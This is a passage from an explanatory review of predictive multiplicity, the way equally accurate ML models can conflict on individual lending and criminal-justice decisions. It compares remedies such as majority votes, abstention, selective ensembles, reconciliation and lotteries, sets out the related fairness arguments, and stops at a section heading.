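Here E₁ and E₂ are the models' mean squared errors, and Ē is the error of a third model whose score is the average of the two. We can check the formula on the four classifiers that are each right on 75 of 100 points, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Each has an error of 0.25. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, where their average score is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25, and both are right on the other 50. So Ē is 0.125 and D is 2(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25), or 0.5, which matches the fraction of points on which they disagree.

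The identity means that two models can differ greatly only if averaging them would greatly reduce the error. The next step is to limit how much averaging could help. If we run two networks with n internal units side by side and average their outputs, the result is a network with 2n units. It can't be more accurate than the best network of that size. If both original networks have errors within ε of the best possible with n units, it follows that

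D ≤ 4(R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

where R(n) is the lowest error that any network with n units can achieve. For example, if doubling the size of the network would reduce the error from 0.200 to 0.199, and ε is 0.001, D is at most 0.008. The root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores is then at most about 0.09.

The result does not require the models to be accurate. Models with an error of 0.2, which may be mostly noise in the labels, will still agree if a larger network couldn't do much better. Eaton and colleagues prove similar bounds for other methods. For decision trees that predict a number, the bound depends on how much the error could fall between depth d and depth 2d. For stacking, which fits a weighted combination of separately trained models, it depends on how much the error could fall between k and 2k models, and they show that the factor of 4 in this bound can't be improved.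 For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, apart from a term for imperfect choices at each step.

Eaton and colleagues advise training models of increasing size, doubling each time, and stopping where the error on held-out data no longer falls much. A developer would do the same for accuracy. If the errors lie between 0 and 1, such a point must exist, because the error can't keep falling by a fixed amount. In theory, though, we might have to go up to 2¹⁰⁰ units to be sure of finding a doubling that lowers the error by no more than 0.01. Real error curves flatten much sooner, though often slowly. They cite studies of large neural networks in which the excess error shrinks in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.05 and −0.5. At those rates, each doubling reduces the bound by between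 3% and 29%, if ε is negligible.

The hardest assumption to meet is a small ε, which requires each model to be close to the best of its size on the whole population. A network trained on a few hundred molecules may be far from that, which would explain how the chemistry models could disagree so much without contradicting the theory. The bound also doesn't cover updates where the population has changed, for example because a lender has started to serve a new country.

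The bound also limits how much the two models' scores differ, not how many answers change. If one model scores everybody at 0.47 and the other at 0.53, D is only 0.0036, but with a threshold of 0.5 they disagree about everyone. Eaton and colleagues report no experiments, so it remains to be tested how tight the bound is for models in ordinary use.

### Stability can preserve old errors

The main objection to reducing churn is that some answers ought to change. Suppose an old model gives a group of loan applicants a score of 0.3, but 60% of them would repay. If the developer trains the new model by distillation with λ at 0.4, its average target is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.42. That is below a cutoff of 0.5, so the new model still rejects the whole group. Churn is zero, but the model is right about only 40% of these applicants, while a model trained on the labels alone would be right about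 60%. The new model would accept the group only if λ were above two thirds.

In the chemistry study, Prastalo and Jablonka applied the twin method to a network already trained on a large collection of molecules, using the penalty they had chosen for the small networks. On one of the datasets about whether molecules enter the brain, churn fell from 4.7% to almost zero because the networks had learned to give every molecule the more common answer, which made them 78% accurate. With a penalty thirty times weaker, accuracy was 88%.

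Low churn therefore means little unless accuracy is also reported, and even the two together don't show who is worse off after an update. Developers should also report corrections and negative flips separately for each group that matters. In the chemistry study, overall churn on the liver enzyme dataset was 13.3%, but it was 25.1% for the 30% of molecules that the enzyme processes and 8.2% for the others.

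Some negative flips are unavoidable. Suppose the old model rejected 100 applicants with the same features, 60 of whom would have repaid. A new model that accepts all 100 makes 60 corrections and 40 negative flips. Because the applicants have the same features, no model can make all 60 corrections without the 40 negative flips. A rule that forbade any negative flips would therefore keep the 60 errors in place.

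Retraining the old model with a new seed shows how many negative flips are due to chance. If the new seed alone causes negative flips on 3% of cases and the real update causes them on 3.2%, an ensemble or codistillation might remove most of them. If the update causes them on 8%, the new data or settings are probably responsible, and the developer should look at which cases changed.

The developer then has to decide how much worse a new error is than an old one. Update A makes three corrections for each negative flip, and update B makes 1.2. A developer who considers a negative flip twice as bad as leaving an old error in place should accept update A and reject update B, although both raise accuracy by the same amount. A developer who considers it four times as bad should keep the old model.

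## Deciding the cases on which models conflict

No matter how well a developer controls churn, equally good models will still conflict about some people, and somebody has to decide those cases. Suppose the models in the five-model example decide loan applications. For person 8, models A, C and E output "no", and models B and D output "yes". All five are 80% accurate, so the lender can't use accuracy to choose between them. The lender has five main options.

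| Option | What it needs | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several models, all run on every case | Computing power | The vote is close, or most models share an error |
| Abstention | A pool of models and somebody who can decide the withheld cases | Reviewers' time and a delay for the applicant | There are too many cases, or reviewers do no better than the models |
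| Reconciliation | Labelled data about similar people | More data and a more complicated model | The models agree on a wrong answer, or still fall on both sides of the threshold |
| Drawing lots | A scarce good and several people with a claim to it | Some of the good goes to weaker claims | Nothing is scarce, or the claims are clearly unequal |
| Favourable answer | An answer that is clearly better for the person | More errors of one kind | There are many contested cases, or the answer harms somebody else |

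### Following the majority

Person 8 loses the vote by three to two, but five other models from the same recipe might have voted the other way. Suppose 40% of retrained models output "yes" on person 8, as in this sample. A new set of five then has three "yes" votes with probability 23.0%, four with 7.7% and five with 1.0%, so the majority changes to "yes" about 32% of the time. Five models give only a rough estimate of the true share, however. If we treat every share as equally likely before seeing the votes, the chance of a reversal is 39%.

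Taking a vote of five models hardly reduces the effect of chance on person 8's decision. Two single models would disagree about this person 48% of the time, and two five-model votes would disagree 43% of the time. The table shows how often two separate votes disagree, assuming that the models are trained independently with the same recipe.

| Share of retrained models that output "yes" | Two single models | Two votes of 5 | Two votes of 21 | Two votes of 101 |
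|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% | 29% | 4% |
| 45% | 50% | 48% | 44% | 26% |

The result of even a large vote can depend on a couple of models. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, 101 models split 51 to 50, and training two more might have reversed the result.

A larger vote makes the answer more stable but not more accurate. The correct answer for person 8 was "yes". If 40% of retrained models output "yes", a majority vote of 101 models would refuse this person 98% of the time. Eaton and colleagues describe an extreme case for stacking, which fits a weighted combination of models. If one model in 1,000 is perfect and the rest are useless, two developers who each stack ten models will probably both miss the perfect one. Their results will then agree closely, but both will be poor.

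If one kind of error is worse than the other, the majority answer may not be the best summary of the votes either. Cooper and colleagues show this by adding up the penalties for contradicting each model. Refusing person 8 contradicts two models, and accepting contradicts three. If a wrong refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong loan, accepting has the lower total penalty. But a lender who has already moved the decision threshold to account for this difference would count it twice by also weighting the votes.

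### Withholding the prediction

In the method that Cooper and colleagues propose, the system answers only when the models agree strongly enough. It has four steps:

1. Draw 101 bootstrap resamples of the training data and train one model on each.
2. Run all 101 models on the person's record and count the "yes" and "no" outputs.
3. Calculate self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree.
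4. If self-consistency is at least 0.75, give the majority answer. Otherwise, withhold the prediction and pass the case to another procedure.

The threshold is stricter than it sounds. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree. With only five models, a split of four to one gives a self-consistency of 0.6, so the system gives a prediction only if all five agree, and it would withhold one for person 8.

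Cooper and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of model. With random forests, about half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. They also used Old Adult, a census dataset of 30,162 people, to predict whether each person earned at least $50,000. Single random forests were wrong on 17% of these cases. The method was wrong on about 8% of the cases it answered, and the error among the cases it withheld was close to 40%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that users choose the threshold to suit the task.

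Withholding predictions therefore removes many errors, but somebody has to decide the withheld cases. To withhold fewer predictions, Cooper and colleagues also tried double ensembling, which they call super ensembling. Each of the 101 models is itself a majority vote of 51 models, so the developer trains 5,151 in all. This took under an hour on common fairness datasets. The table shows the results for random forests by group.

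| Dataset and group | Error, single model | Withheld, simple method | Error on the rest | Withheld, double ensembling | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 36.9% | 53.9% | 23.3% | 10.6% | 32.3% |
| COMPAS, white | 35.9% | 53.6% | 23.9% | 10.8% | 30.2% |
| Old Adult, women | 9.0% | 11.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Old Adult, men | 21.2% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 17.3% |

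Double ensembling withholds fewer cases because the inner votes remove some of the variation before the system measures agreement. If 60% of single models output "yes" for a person, their self-consistency is 0.52. If the 51 models in each inner vote were independent, 93% of the votes would be "yes" and self-consistency would be 0.87, so the system would answer. In the actual method, each inner group is trained on a single resample, so the gain is smaller. The additional cases it answers are harder, so the error on answered cases rises.

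On Old Adult, the simple method withheld predictions for men two and a half times as often as for women. Cooper and colleagues say this is arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions, and they report that such imbalances were rare across their datasets. Whether it is better depends on what happens to the withheld cases, which might go to a careful reviewer or wait for weeks.

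Equal rates of withholding don't guarantee equal treatment either. On COMPAS, the simple method withheld predictions almost equally often for non-white and white defendants, but it widened the gap between their predicted reoffending rates from 13.0 to 24.3 percentage points. Single random forests predicted that 48.0% of non-white and 35.0% of white defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who still received a prediction from the simple method, the figures were 45.6% and 21.3%.

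Reviewers would have to decide 284 of every 1,000 cases for men in Old Adult, and more than half of all cases on COMPAS. In Old Adult, the models would make about 77 errors on the other 716 men, compared with 212 errors if a single model decided all 1,000 cases. Reviewers would therefore improve on the single model overall if they were wrong on fewer than 48% of their cases, which is only slightly better than chance. But to justify their time, they also have to beat the models' majority vote on those same cases. Two reviewers may also disagree, and the applicant's result would then depend on who read the file.

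### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a different rule for withholding an answer. They train several models, count the votes for the two most common answers, and test whether a split this uneven would be likely if the two answers were equally common among all retrained models. If the test is significant at a chosen level, usually 5%, the ensemble gives the answer with more votes, and otherwise it abstains. They prove that, for any input, the chance that the ensemble contradicts the most common answer among all retrained models is at most the chosen level.

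The two rules differ more as the number of models grows. The table shows the closest split at which each one gives an answer.

| Models | Selective ensemble, 5% level | Self-consistency of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 5 to 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 18 to 2 |
| 101 | 61 to 40 | 87 to 14 |

A selective ensemble of five models always abstains at the 5% level, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25%. Black and colleagues found this in their experiments.

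"Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions" tested ensembles that abstain when the vote among their models is too close. It used seven datasets about credit, income, medicine and images. For each tabular dataset, the researchers trained 500 networks with different starting weights and drew 24 ensembles of each size from them. When they compared 24 single networks, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test cases in a small German credit dataset and on 3.7% to 9.8% in the other six datasets. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted each other. With ten models, they abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in the other datasets. With 20 models, they abstained on 16.5% and 1.4% to 3.6%. Results were similar when the networks differed only by the omission of one training example.

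The finding of no contradictions must leave out cases where one ensemble answers and another abstains. If 85% of retrained models give the same answer for a person, an ensemble of ten answers only 54% of the time. About half the time, one of two such ensembles would give a decision while the other sent the case for review. Abstention replaces a conflict between "yes" and "no" with a milder one between an answer and no answer. Black and colleagues prove a theoretical limit that does count these cases. Two ensembles treat at most 2(α + β) of inputs differently, where α is the significance level and β the abstention rate. With α at 5% and β at 4%, the limit is 18%.

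Cooper and colleagues object that a selective ensemble can identify the most common answer with confidence even when it is only slightly more common than the other. If 55% of retrained models output "yes", nearly every ensemble of 5,000 will answer "yes" rather than abstain, so the result no longer depends on the seed, even though 45% of the models disagree. A selective ensemble tests whether another ensemble would reach the same result, while a self-consistency threshold tests whether another single model would. For a lender who deploys the whole ensemble, disagreement between single models matters only if a close vote is itself a reason not to decide, which is part of the wider argument about whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone.

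Neither rule determines how to explain a refusal. On the German credit data, Black and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of the five features that most influenced their decisions about a given person. Averaging the explanations over an ensemble made them more consistent.

### Choosing which cases a person should review

Counting votes leaves out how close each model was to changing its answer. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, from September 2026, accounts for this by combining the ensemble's margin, which depends on how far the ensemble's score is from the threshold, with how much each member's score moves under small random changes to that member's internal representation of the input. Cases with a low combined score go to an expert.

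The paper separates two failures of such a system. An audit risk is a wrong prediction that nobody reviews, and an audit cost is a correct prediction that an expert reviews. The experiments used language models, some on language tasks and some fine-tuned to classify rows of a table. Auditing with an ensemble left far fewer errors unreviewed than auditing with one model, but referred moderately more predictions to experts. Small ensembles typically had a lower audit cost but a higher audit risk than the average over the whole Rashomon set.

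These results assume that the expert is always right. No consistency score can reliably catch errors that all the models share, as the paper acknowledges, so a reviewer should also see a random sample of cases where the models agree.

### Reconciling the models

Instead of choosing between conflicting models, a developer can use the conflict to improve them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, start from the fact that nobody can observe one person's probability of repaying a loan, because the person either repays or does not. We can, however, measure the average rate in a large group. If two models give a group very different average scores, at least one of them must be wrong about that group. The procedure is:

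1. Find the people whose two scores differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share α of the population.
2. Divide them into those whom the first model scores higher and those whom the second scores higher.
3. In each group, compare both models' average scores with the rate that the data show.
4. Take the model and group with the largest error, allowing for group size, and shift that model's scores for the group by the size of the error.
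5. Repeat from the first step.

Suppose two models predict the probability that each of 10,000 borrowers will repay, and their predictions differ by more than 0.1 for 2,000 of them. The first model's prediction is higher for 1,200 of these people. Its average for this group is 0.62, the second model's is 0.44, and 600 of the 1,200 repaid, a rate of 0.50. The first model is 0.12 too high on average, so the developer subtracts 0.12 from its predictions for the group. This brings the first model closer to the second and makes it more accurate. Because the group is 12% of all borrowers, the first model's mean squared error falls by 0.12 × 0.12², or about 0.0017.

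Every round must reduce the error. If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of people, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' averages on that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the true rate. Correcting it reduces that model's squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. With α at 5%, ε at 0.1 and a starting squared error of 0.2 for each model, it takes at most 6,400 rounds, and far fewer if the errors are as large as in the example.

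Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. They explain that experiments have found many good models in conflict because they searched within a fixed class, such as linear classifiers, and a model that reconciles two conflicting ones may fall outside that class. A lender that must use a simple scorecard may therefore be unable to apply the result directly.

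Of the four classifiers that are each right on 75 of 100 points, a and b disagree on 50. Classifier a answers "yes" on all of these points and b answers "no", while the correct answer is "yes" for half. Reconciliation moves both to a score of 0.5 on these points. The models now agree, and their squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.125, but a score of 0.5 gives no basis for a decision. If the developer had started with c and d instead, the reconciled models would have been right on all 50 of these points and given the other 50 a score of 0.5. A person's result can therefore still depend on which two models the developer happened to train.

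In this example, reconciling the two reconciled models solves the problem. Every "yes" point gets a score of 0.75 and every "no" point gets 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all 100 points correctly. This rarely works on real data, because labels are noisy and samples are finite.

Roth and colleagues state that the method guarantees agreement, not truth. If it rains on half of all days, it is impossible to tell from data on rain and dates alone whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or half the days were certain to be wet. The guarantee covers only most people in the population from which the data came. Two scores within ε of each other can still be on opposite sides of a threshold.

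### Reconciliation in practice

The amount of data the theory requires does not depend on how complex the models are. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested the algorithm on five tabular datasets, including COMPAS and German credit, and used it to choose among competing models and to reduce conflicts between them. The algorithm works only on predictions, so the procedure is the same for any type of data, as the paper argues. But the tests did not include images or text, where models might share more errors or conflict on groups too small to check.

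In January 2026, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, extended reconciliation from two models to a whole collection of good ones. They offer three methods, which a developer can combine:

- Outlier correction looks for people whose recorded outcome contradicts the average prediction of the good models. It reverses the label if the person is in the training data, and replaces it with the average prediction if the person is in the validation data.
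- Local patching compares each model's scores with the outcomes of similar people in the validation data. If most of the errors are in one direction, it shifts the model's score for the new person. It keeps the change only if the squared error among the similar people doesn't rise.
- Pairwise reconciliation repeatedly takes the models that disagree most and corrects the one that does worse on the cases in dispute. The correction moves it partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models.

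Unlike the original procedure, pairwise reconciliation starts with the largest conflicts and checks each correction on held-out data. Haghighat and colleagues report that it often brought ambiguity and discrepancy close to zero with competitive accuracy. It can't correct an error that all the models share, so they add the other two methods. They also suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, which would help a lender that needs a simple scorecard.

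The other methods need care when outcomes are noisy. Suppose 4 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted and every model correctly scores their risk at 0.2. The score is too high for the 16 who repaid, so local patching might test lowering it to 0. That would raise the squared error from 0.16 to 0.20, so the check rejects the change. But if outlier correction has already replaced the four defaulters' labels with 0.2, the same change lowers the error from 0.032 to 0.008, and the check accepts it. The models then all give these borrowers a risk of 0. Whether this happens depends on the cut-offs the developer sets, and it is worth testing before using the two methods together.

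Low disagreement after reconciliation also has a narrower meaning than low disagreement between retrained models, because the procedure reduces disagreement only within one collection of models. A second developer who started with different models and validation data could reach a different consensus. The relevant test for person 8 would be to run the whole procedure twice and compare the results.

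Haghighat and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Du, Ngo and Wu, which adjusts a single score, such as an ensemble's average, until it is calibrated on many overlapping groups at once. They say it improves measures of fairness but generally adds bias to the predictions. The method avoids reconciling pairs of models, but as with any group calibration, models calibrated on the same groups can still differ on individuals.

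### Drawing lots

Some decisions allocate a scarce good, such as places on a training programme. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that such allocations should often be partly random. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness concerns people's claims to a good. If two people have a claim and only one can receive the good, holding a lottery respects the loser's claim by giving that person a chance that a fixed ranking would not.

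They also argue that if every employer or lender uses similar models and picks the same candidates, nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done, and everyone keeps relying on the same untested judgement.

A lottery would lose the least if it were limited to people on whom good models disagree. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and the models all select the same 80 applicants, disagree about another 40, and all reject the rest. Filling the remaining 20 places by lottery gives each of the 40 a one in two chance. If the data don't show who among the 40 would benefit more, the lottery loses nothing on average.

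One objection to a lottery is that it can pass over the applicant with the stronger claim. The programme could give stronger claims a better chance, but it would need a way to measure their strength. The share of retrained models that favour an applicant, p(x), isn't suitable because it measures how stable the recipe's answer is, not how much the applicant needs the place.

Lotteries also lose accuracy when the models' votes carry information about the outcome. In a group where 60% would succeed, accepting each person at random with 60% probability is right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for accepting everyone. This is a reason to draw lots only when the number of places is too small to accept everyone.

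The argument for a lottery is also hard to extend to decisions where nothing is scarce. A court can release every defendant it considers safe, so no shortage would justify a lottery over who stays in prison. Loans are in between, since a lender can usually lend to everyone it expects to repay.

Another objection is that a developer who deploys one retrained model is already running a lottery, with the random seed as the draw. But that lottery is hidden, and the same people lose every time the lender uses that model. Cooper and colleagues make a similar complaint about systems that present what is effectively a coin flip as a prediction. In an open lottery, applicants would be told that chance decided, and somebody would have chosen the odds and could defend them. It would still need safeguards, such as a limit on how often an applicant can enter and a record of each draw, so that staff can't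 repeat it until a preferred candidate wins.

### Giving the favourable answer

The lender could also accept person 8 because at least one good model would. Roth and colleagues suggest either this or review by an expert panel for people on whom the models still disagree after reconciliation. They reason that both options are practical if only about 1% of people are in this position.

Accepting every contested applicant costs a lender more as the number of contested cases grows. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants are contested, 60% of them would repay, and a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. Accepting all 40 earns 24 units and loses 48, a net loss equal to the profit on 24 repaid loans. The lender may find that acceptable to avoid arbitrary refusals. But on the COMPAS rearrest data, 44% of people had a conflicting prediction from at least one good linear classifier, and a court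 could not release all of them without largely abandoning the tool.

The outcome of the rule also depends on how many models the developer trains, because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one model that favours the applicant. A workable rule has to set both the number of models and the share that must favour the applicant, for example 20 out of 100.

Sometimes no answer is clearly favourable. A needless operation may harm a patient, as may a missed tumour, and releasing a defendant may affect a victim. When goods are scarce, giving one to an applicant on whom the models disagree takes it from another applicant.

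### Five rules for a vote of three to two

The table applies several of these rules to person 8, whose scores from models A to E were 0.45, 0.55, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.48. The last column gives the chance that five newly trained models would change the result, assuming 40% of retrained models output "yes".

| Rule | Result with models A to E | Chance that five fresh models change it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "No" | 32% |
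| Average score, threshold 0.5 | "No", with an average of 0.496 | about 46%, if scores follow a bell curve |
| Answer only if all five agree, otherwise refer to a person | Referred | 9% |
| "Yes" if any model outputs "yes" | "Yes" | 8% |
| Lottery with odds equal to the vote share | 40% chance of "yes" | 65% chance of different odds |

The calculation for the average score treats the mean and spread of the five scores as the true values and doesn't use the 40%. Reconciliation is missing because its result would depend on outcomes for people similar to person 8, which the five scores don't include.

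Referral and the favourable answer are the two rules least likely to change, but training more models usually costs the lender less, at least for small tabular data. If 95 of 100 models output "no", the three-to-two split was due to chance, and the lender can refuse with some confidence that retraining would not change the answer. If the split is 60 to 40, the case is contested and the lender needs a rule. It should choose that rule before it sees the votes, because afterwards it could find a reasonable rule to justify refusing, accepting or referring person 8.

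## Whether such decisions are unfair, and what to disclose

Suppose the lender deploys model A without looking for conflicts, and so refuses person 8 a loan. Using model B, which is just as accurate, the lender would have approved it. Scholars disagree about whether the lender has wronged person 8 and, if so, how.

### The rejected applicant's question

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue that person 8 can ask why the lender used the model that rejected them instead of an equally accurate one that would have accepted them. Lenders have usually justified a model by its accuracy, which works if only one model reaches the highest accuracy. If several models reach it, accuracy is a reason to choose A over less accurate models, but not over B.

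Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. A developer who keeps whatever model the first seed produced has chosen arbitrarily, while one who finds 50 models equally good on every criterion that matters and then draws one by lot has chosen randomly. Both might end up with model A, but only the second developer can give person 8 a reason for each step in choosing it.

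They therefore propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a list of conditions a model must meet beyond accuracy alone. For a loan model, the rule might require more than 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal true positive rates across groups, meaning that the model approves nearly the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Developers would also record the limits on money, staff and data that restricted their search for a model.

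Several models may meet the rule and still disagree about individuals. Black and colleagues favour a majority vote among the models for government bodies, which have to be consistent. For lenders and employers, they suggest that each company pick one model at random, so that companies don't all use the same one. Picking a new model at random for every decision suits low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show.

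A rejected applicant can't show unfairness just by pointing out that an equally accurate model would have approved them. Someone could construct such a model for any rejected applicant, even one who is certain to default. For example, a model identical to A except that it approves person 8 would differ from A in accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 test cases. Black and colleagues acknowledge that an equally accurate model that reverses the decision always exists in theory. The complaint is stronger if the lender might really have trained a model that approves the applicant. Person 8, whom 40% of retrained models would accept, has a much better case than someone whom one model in a thousand would accept.

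Even a good case doesn't establish a right to the loan. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that no one is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. They accept this, but add that nothing requires using the model that rejects a person either. When places are limited, an applicant who would lose out under the other model could make the same complaint. Applicants can still reasonably demand a considered choice of model, which a meta-rule would provide.

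### Being rejected everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) deny that a single arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone. They argue that an applicant who calls a lender's model arbitrary most plausibly means that it serves the lender's own aims badly, since the model does apply the same rule to everybody. That complaint assumes the lender owes applicants a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. A lender who refuses people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong lies in the use of race. An employer who ignores the criteria in its own job advertisement may also wrong applicants, because it has broken a promise.

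Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when one system decides for a whole sector. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument with the example of hiring. Every employer has some odd preferences, but one employer's preferences do little harm because applicants can try elsewhere. If all employers buy the same software, some applicants can't get a job anywhere.

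The size of the difference depends on the retraining probability p(x). Suppose 30% of retrained models would accept a certain applicant, and there are ten lenders. If each lender trains its own model independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 70%. In both cases, an average of three lenders accept such an applicant.

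Real lenders are unlikely to be fully independent, since many use the same vendors or data. Using different models also doesn't help an applicant whom every good model rejects. Creel and Hellman think a system that shuts people out of a whole sector needs a justification even when there is a good reason for each rejection, and an arbitrary system lacks such reasons.

Variety among lenders can also lead to bad loans. An applicant whom 90% of models reject still has a 65% chance of a loan from at least one of ten independent lenders, even if the 90% are right. A market of independent lenders works much like a single lender who accepts everyone that at least one good model accepts. But Meyer and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and others showing that companies that share recruiting software may hire worse people than if each used its own model.

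The two positions conflict over a finding about American credit scores that Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale discussed in 2014. Of 500,000 files, 29% belonged to consumers whose scores at the three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points. Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. In Creel and Hellman's view, the differences protect people from being rejected by every lender. Black and colleagues point out that the same variety is a safeguard in one argument and a threat in the other. Both positions can be right, because a person whose score at one bureau is far too low is better off if the other two bureaus disagree, but would be better off still if the first score were right.

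Black and colleagues object that American credit law guards against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can borrow elsewhere. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act partly to protect consumers from arbitrary information, and lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations serve other purposes. They help expose the use of forbidden factors, let applicants correct false records, and tell them what to improve. Black and colleagues concede that these statutes require a lender to explain a refusal but not to justify its method, unless it is charged with unequal effects on a protected group. The law therefore gives only indirect support to a general right against arbitrary decisions.

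The disagreement mostly concerns private companies with competitors. A defendant can't ask for a second court, and an immigrant can't apply to another immigration office in the same country. In such cases a single arbitrary model already shuts the person out, so both arguments count against using it.

### Choosing a fairer or simpler model

Other researchers see having many good models mainly as an opportunity. If several models are equally accurate, the developer can choose the one that treats groups most equally or is easiest to understand, without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others that found models with smaller differences between groups in criminal justice, housing and education. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues are also optimistic in their 2024 paper "Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models". Ganesh (2026), in *From Decisions to Multiplicity*,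 cites both papers for the view that developers can choose or combine good models to reduce harm.

A developer can also choose a model that makes it easier for rejected people to do better next time. A lender might tell an applicant that they would have been approved with $10,000 more income. This helps only if the applicant can earn more, and similar advice about age would be useless. Black and colleagues suggest looking for an equally accurate model that relies on things people can change, whereas researchers usually look for the most useful explanation of a fixed model.

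This gives the lender a better answer to person 8, because having the smallest gap between groups is a reason to prefer A to B and having equal accuracy is not. But the lender needs good evidence that the gap really is smaller. Suppose 20 models all have a true approval gap of five points between two groups, and chance in the test data moves each measured gap independently, with a standard deviation of two points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 1.3 points on average, although none of the models is fairer than the rest. Developers should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on data they didn't use to choose it.

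Removing an objectionable feature may not change the outcome. Black and colleagues describe two credit models, from work by Anders and others, that made the same prediction for everyone in the data. One model's decisions were attributed to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. A developer who wants to keep an unequal result can look for a model that produces it from harmless-looking features. Black and colleagues recommend setting limits directly on the outcomes that matter, such as the difference in approval rates.

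The opportunity argument can also conflict with Creel and Hellman's. If a regulator required every lender to find the fairest accurate model, and the lenders used similar data and the same definition of fairness, they might arrive at nearly the same model. The gap between groups would be smaller, but every lender would reject the same people.

### When fairness constraints increase conflict

Long, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) that interventions which optimise only for accuracy and group fairness can increase predictive multiplicity, making decisions about individuals more arbitrary. Models can then score well on both measures and still give many conflicting predictions. The researchers argue that developers should treat arbitrariness as a third measure, and propose an ensemble method that works with any fairness intervention and provably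 makes predictions more consistent.

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, found the same pattern with a small neural network. They used 2,779 records from a survey on the programming website Stack Overflow to predict whether people's applications to Canadian companies had succeeded. They built pools of 20 models by varying the features, the hyperparameters, the seed, or all three. Varying only the seed underestimated the conflicts between models. When they also required each model to be about equally accurate for different groups, the models disagreed more, even though the requirement was stricter.

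Adding a fairness condition to a fixed set of models can only remove models, so it can't raise ambiguity, the share of people with at least one conflicting prediction. It can raise average disagreement if the remaining models are less alike. Ganesh and colleagues' pools all contained 20 models, so they didn't simply shrink one set. Many interventions also change the models themselves. Suppose a lender lowers the threshold for one group from 0.5 to 0.4 to equalise approval rates. If 10% of the group have average scores within 0.05 of the old threshold and 25% have average scores within 0.05 of the new one, 2.5 times as many people have results that could easily change with a new seed. The lender's fairness report would show that approval rates are now closer, but not that more results are unstable.

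The evidence from job applications comes from one dataset, with about 556 people in the test data. It shows that group fairness doesn't guarantee stable individual decisions, but not how often fairness interventions make those decisions less stable.

### What lay people judge unfair

Meyer and colleagues surveyed online workers, as people who might be subject to such models' decisions. In a preliminary survey, 199 people rated the stakes and uncertainty of various tasks, and the researchers used the ratings to choose eight tasks for the main study. Each participant in the main study read an explanation of how good models can conflict and had to pass a comprehension check. They then judged how fair a model for one task was, learned how conflicting models affected that task, and judged the model's fairness again.

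Learning about the conflicts did not significantly change participants' overall judgement of fairness. They were more likely to say that the model's outcomes might be unfair than that it was wrong to use the model. Researchers had mostly expected the reverse, because they argue that choosing a model arbitrarily makes the procedure unfair. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about other aspects of machine learning, such as whether they can understand a decision or do anything about it.

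The participants had much clearer opinions about what to do when two models disagree. The researchers offered six options:

- keep the original model's answer
- train a more complex model and use its answer
- let a human expert decide
- give the favourable outcome
- give the unfavourable outcome
- choose at random

Participants preferred the human expert, though preferences varied with the stakes and with whether the task involved a reward or a punishment. Of the six options, they liked random choice least, and they also strongly opposed keeping the original model's answer.

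These results are awkward for advocates of lotteries, who see an open draw as fairer than a hidden one. Popular opinion doesn't settle what is fair, and the participants were judging imagined cases. They may also have assumed that the expert would be right, although experts can disagree, as models can. But the survey suggests that lenders who draw lots should expect applicants to object and be ready to explain why the draw is fair.

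### Three legal arguments

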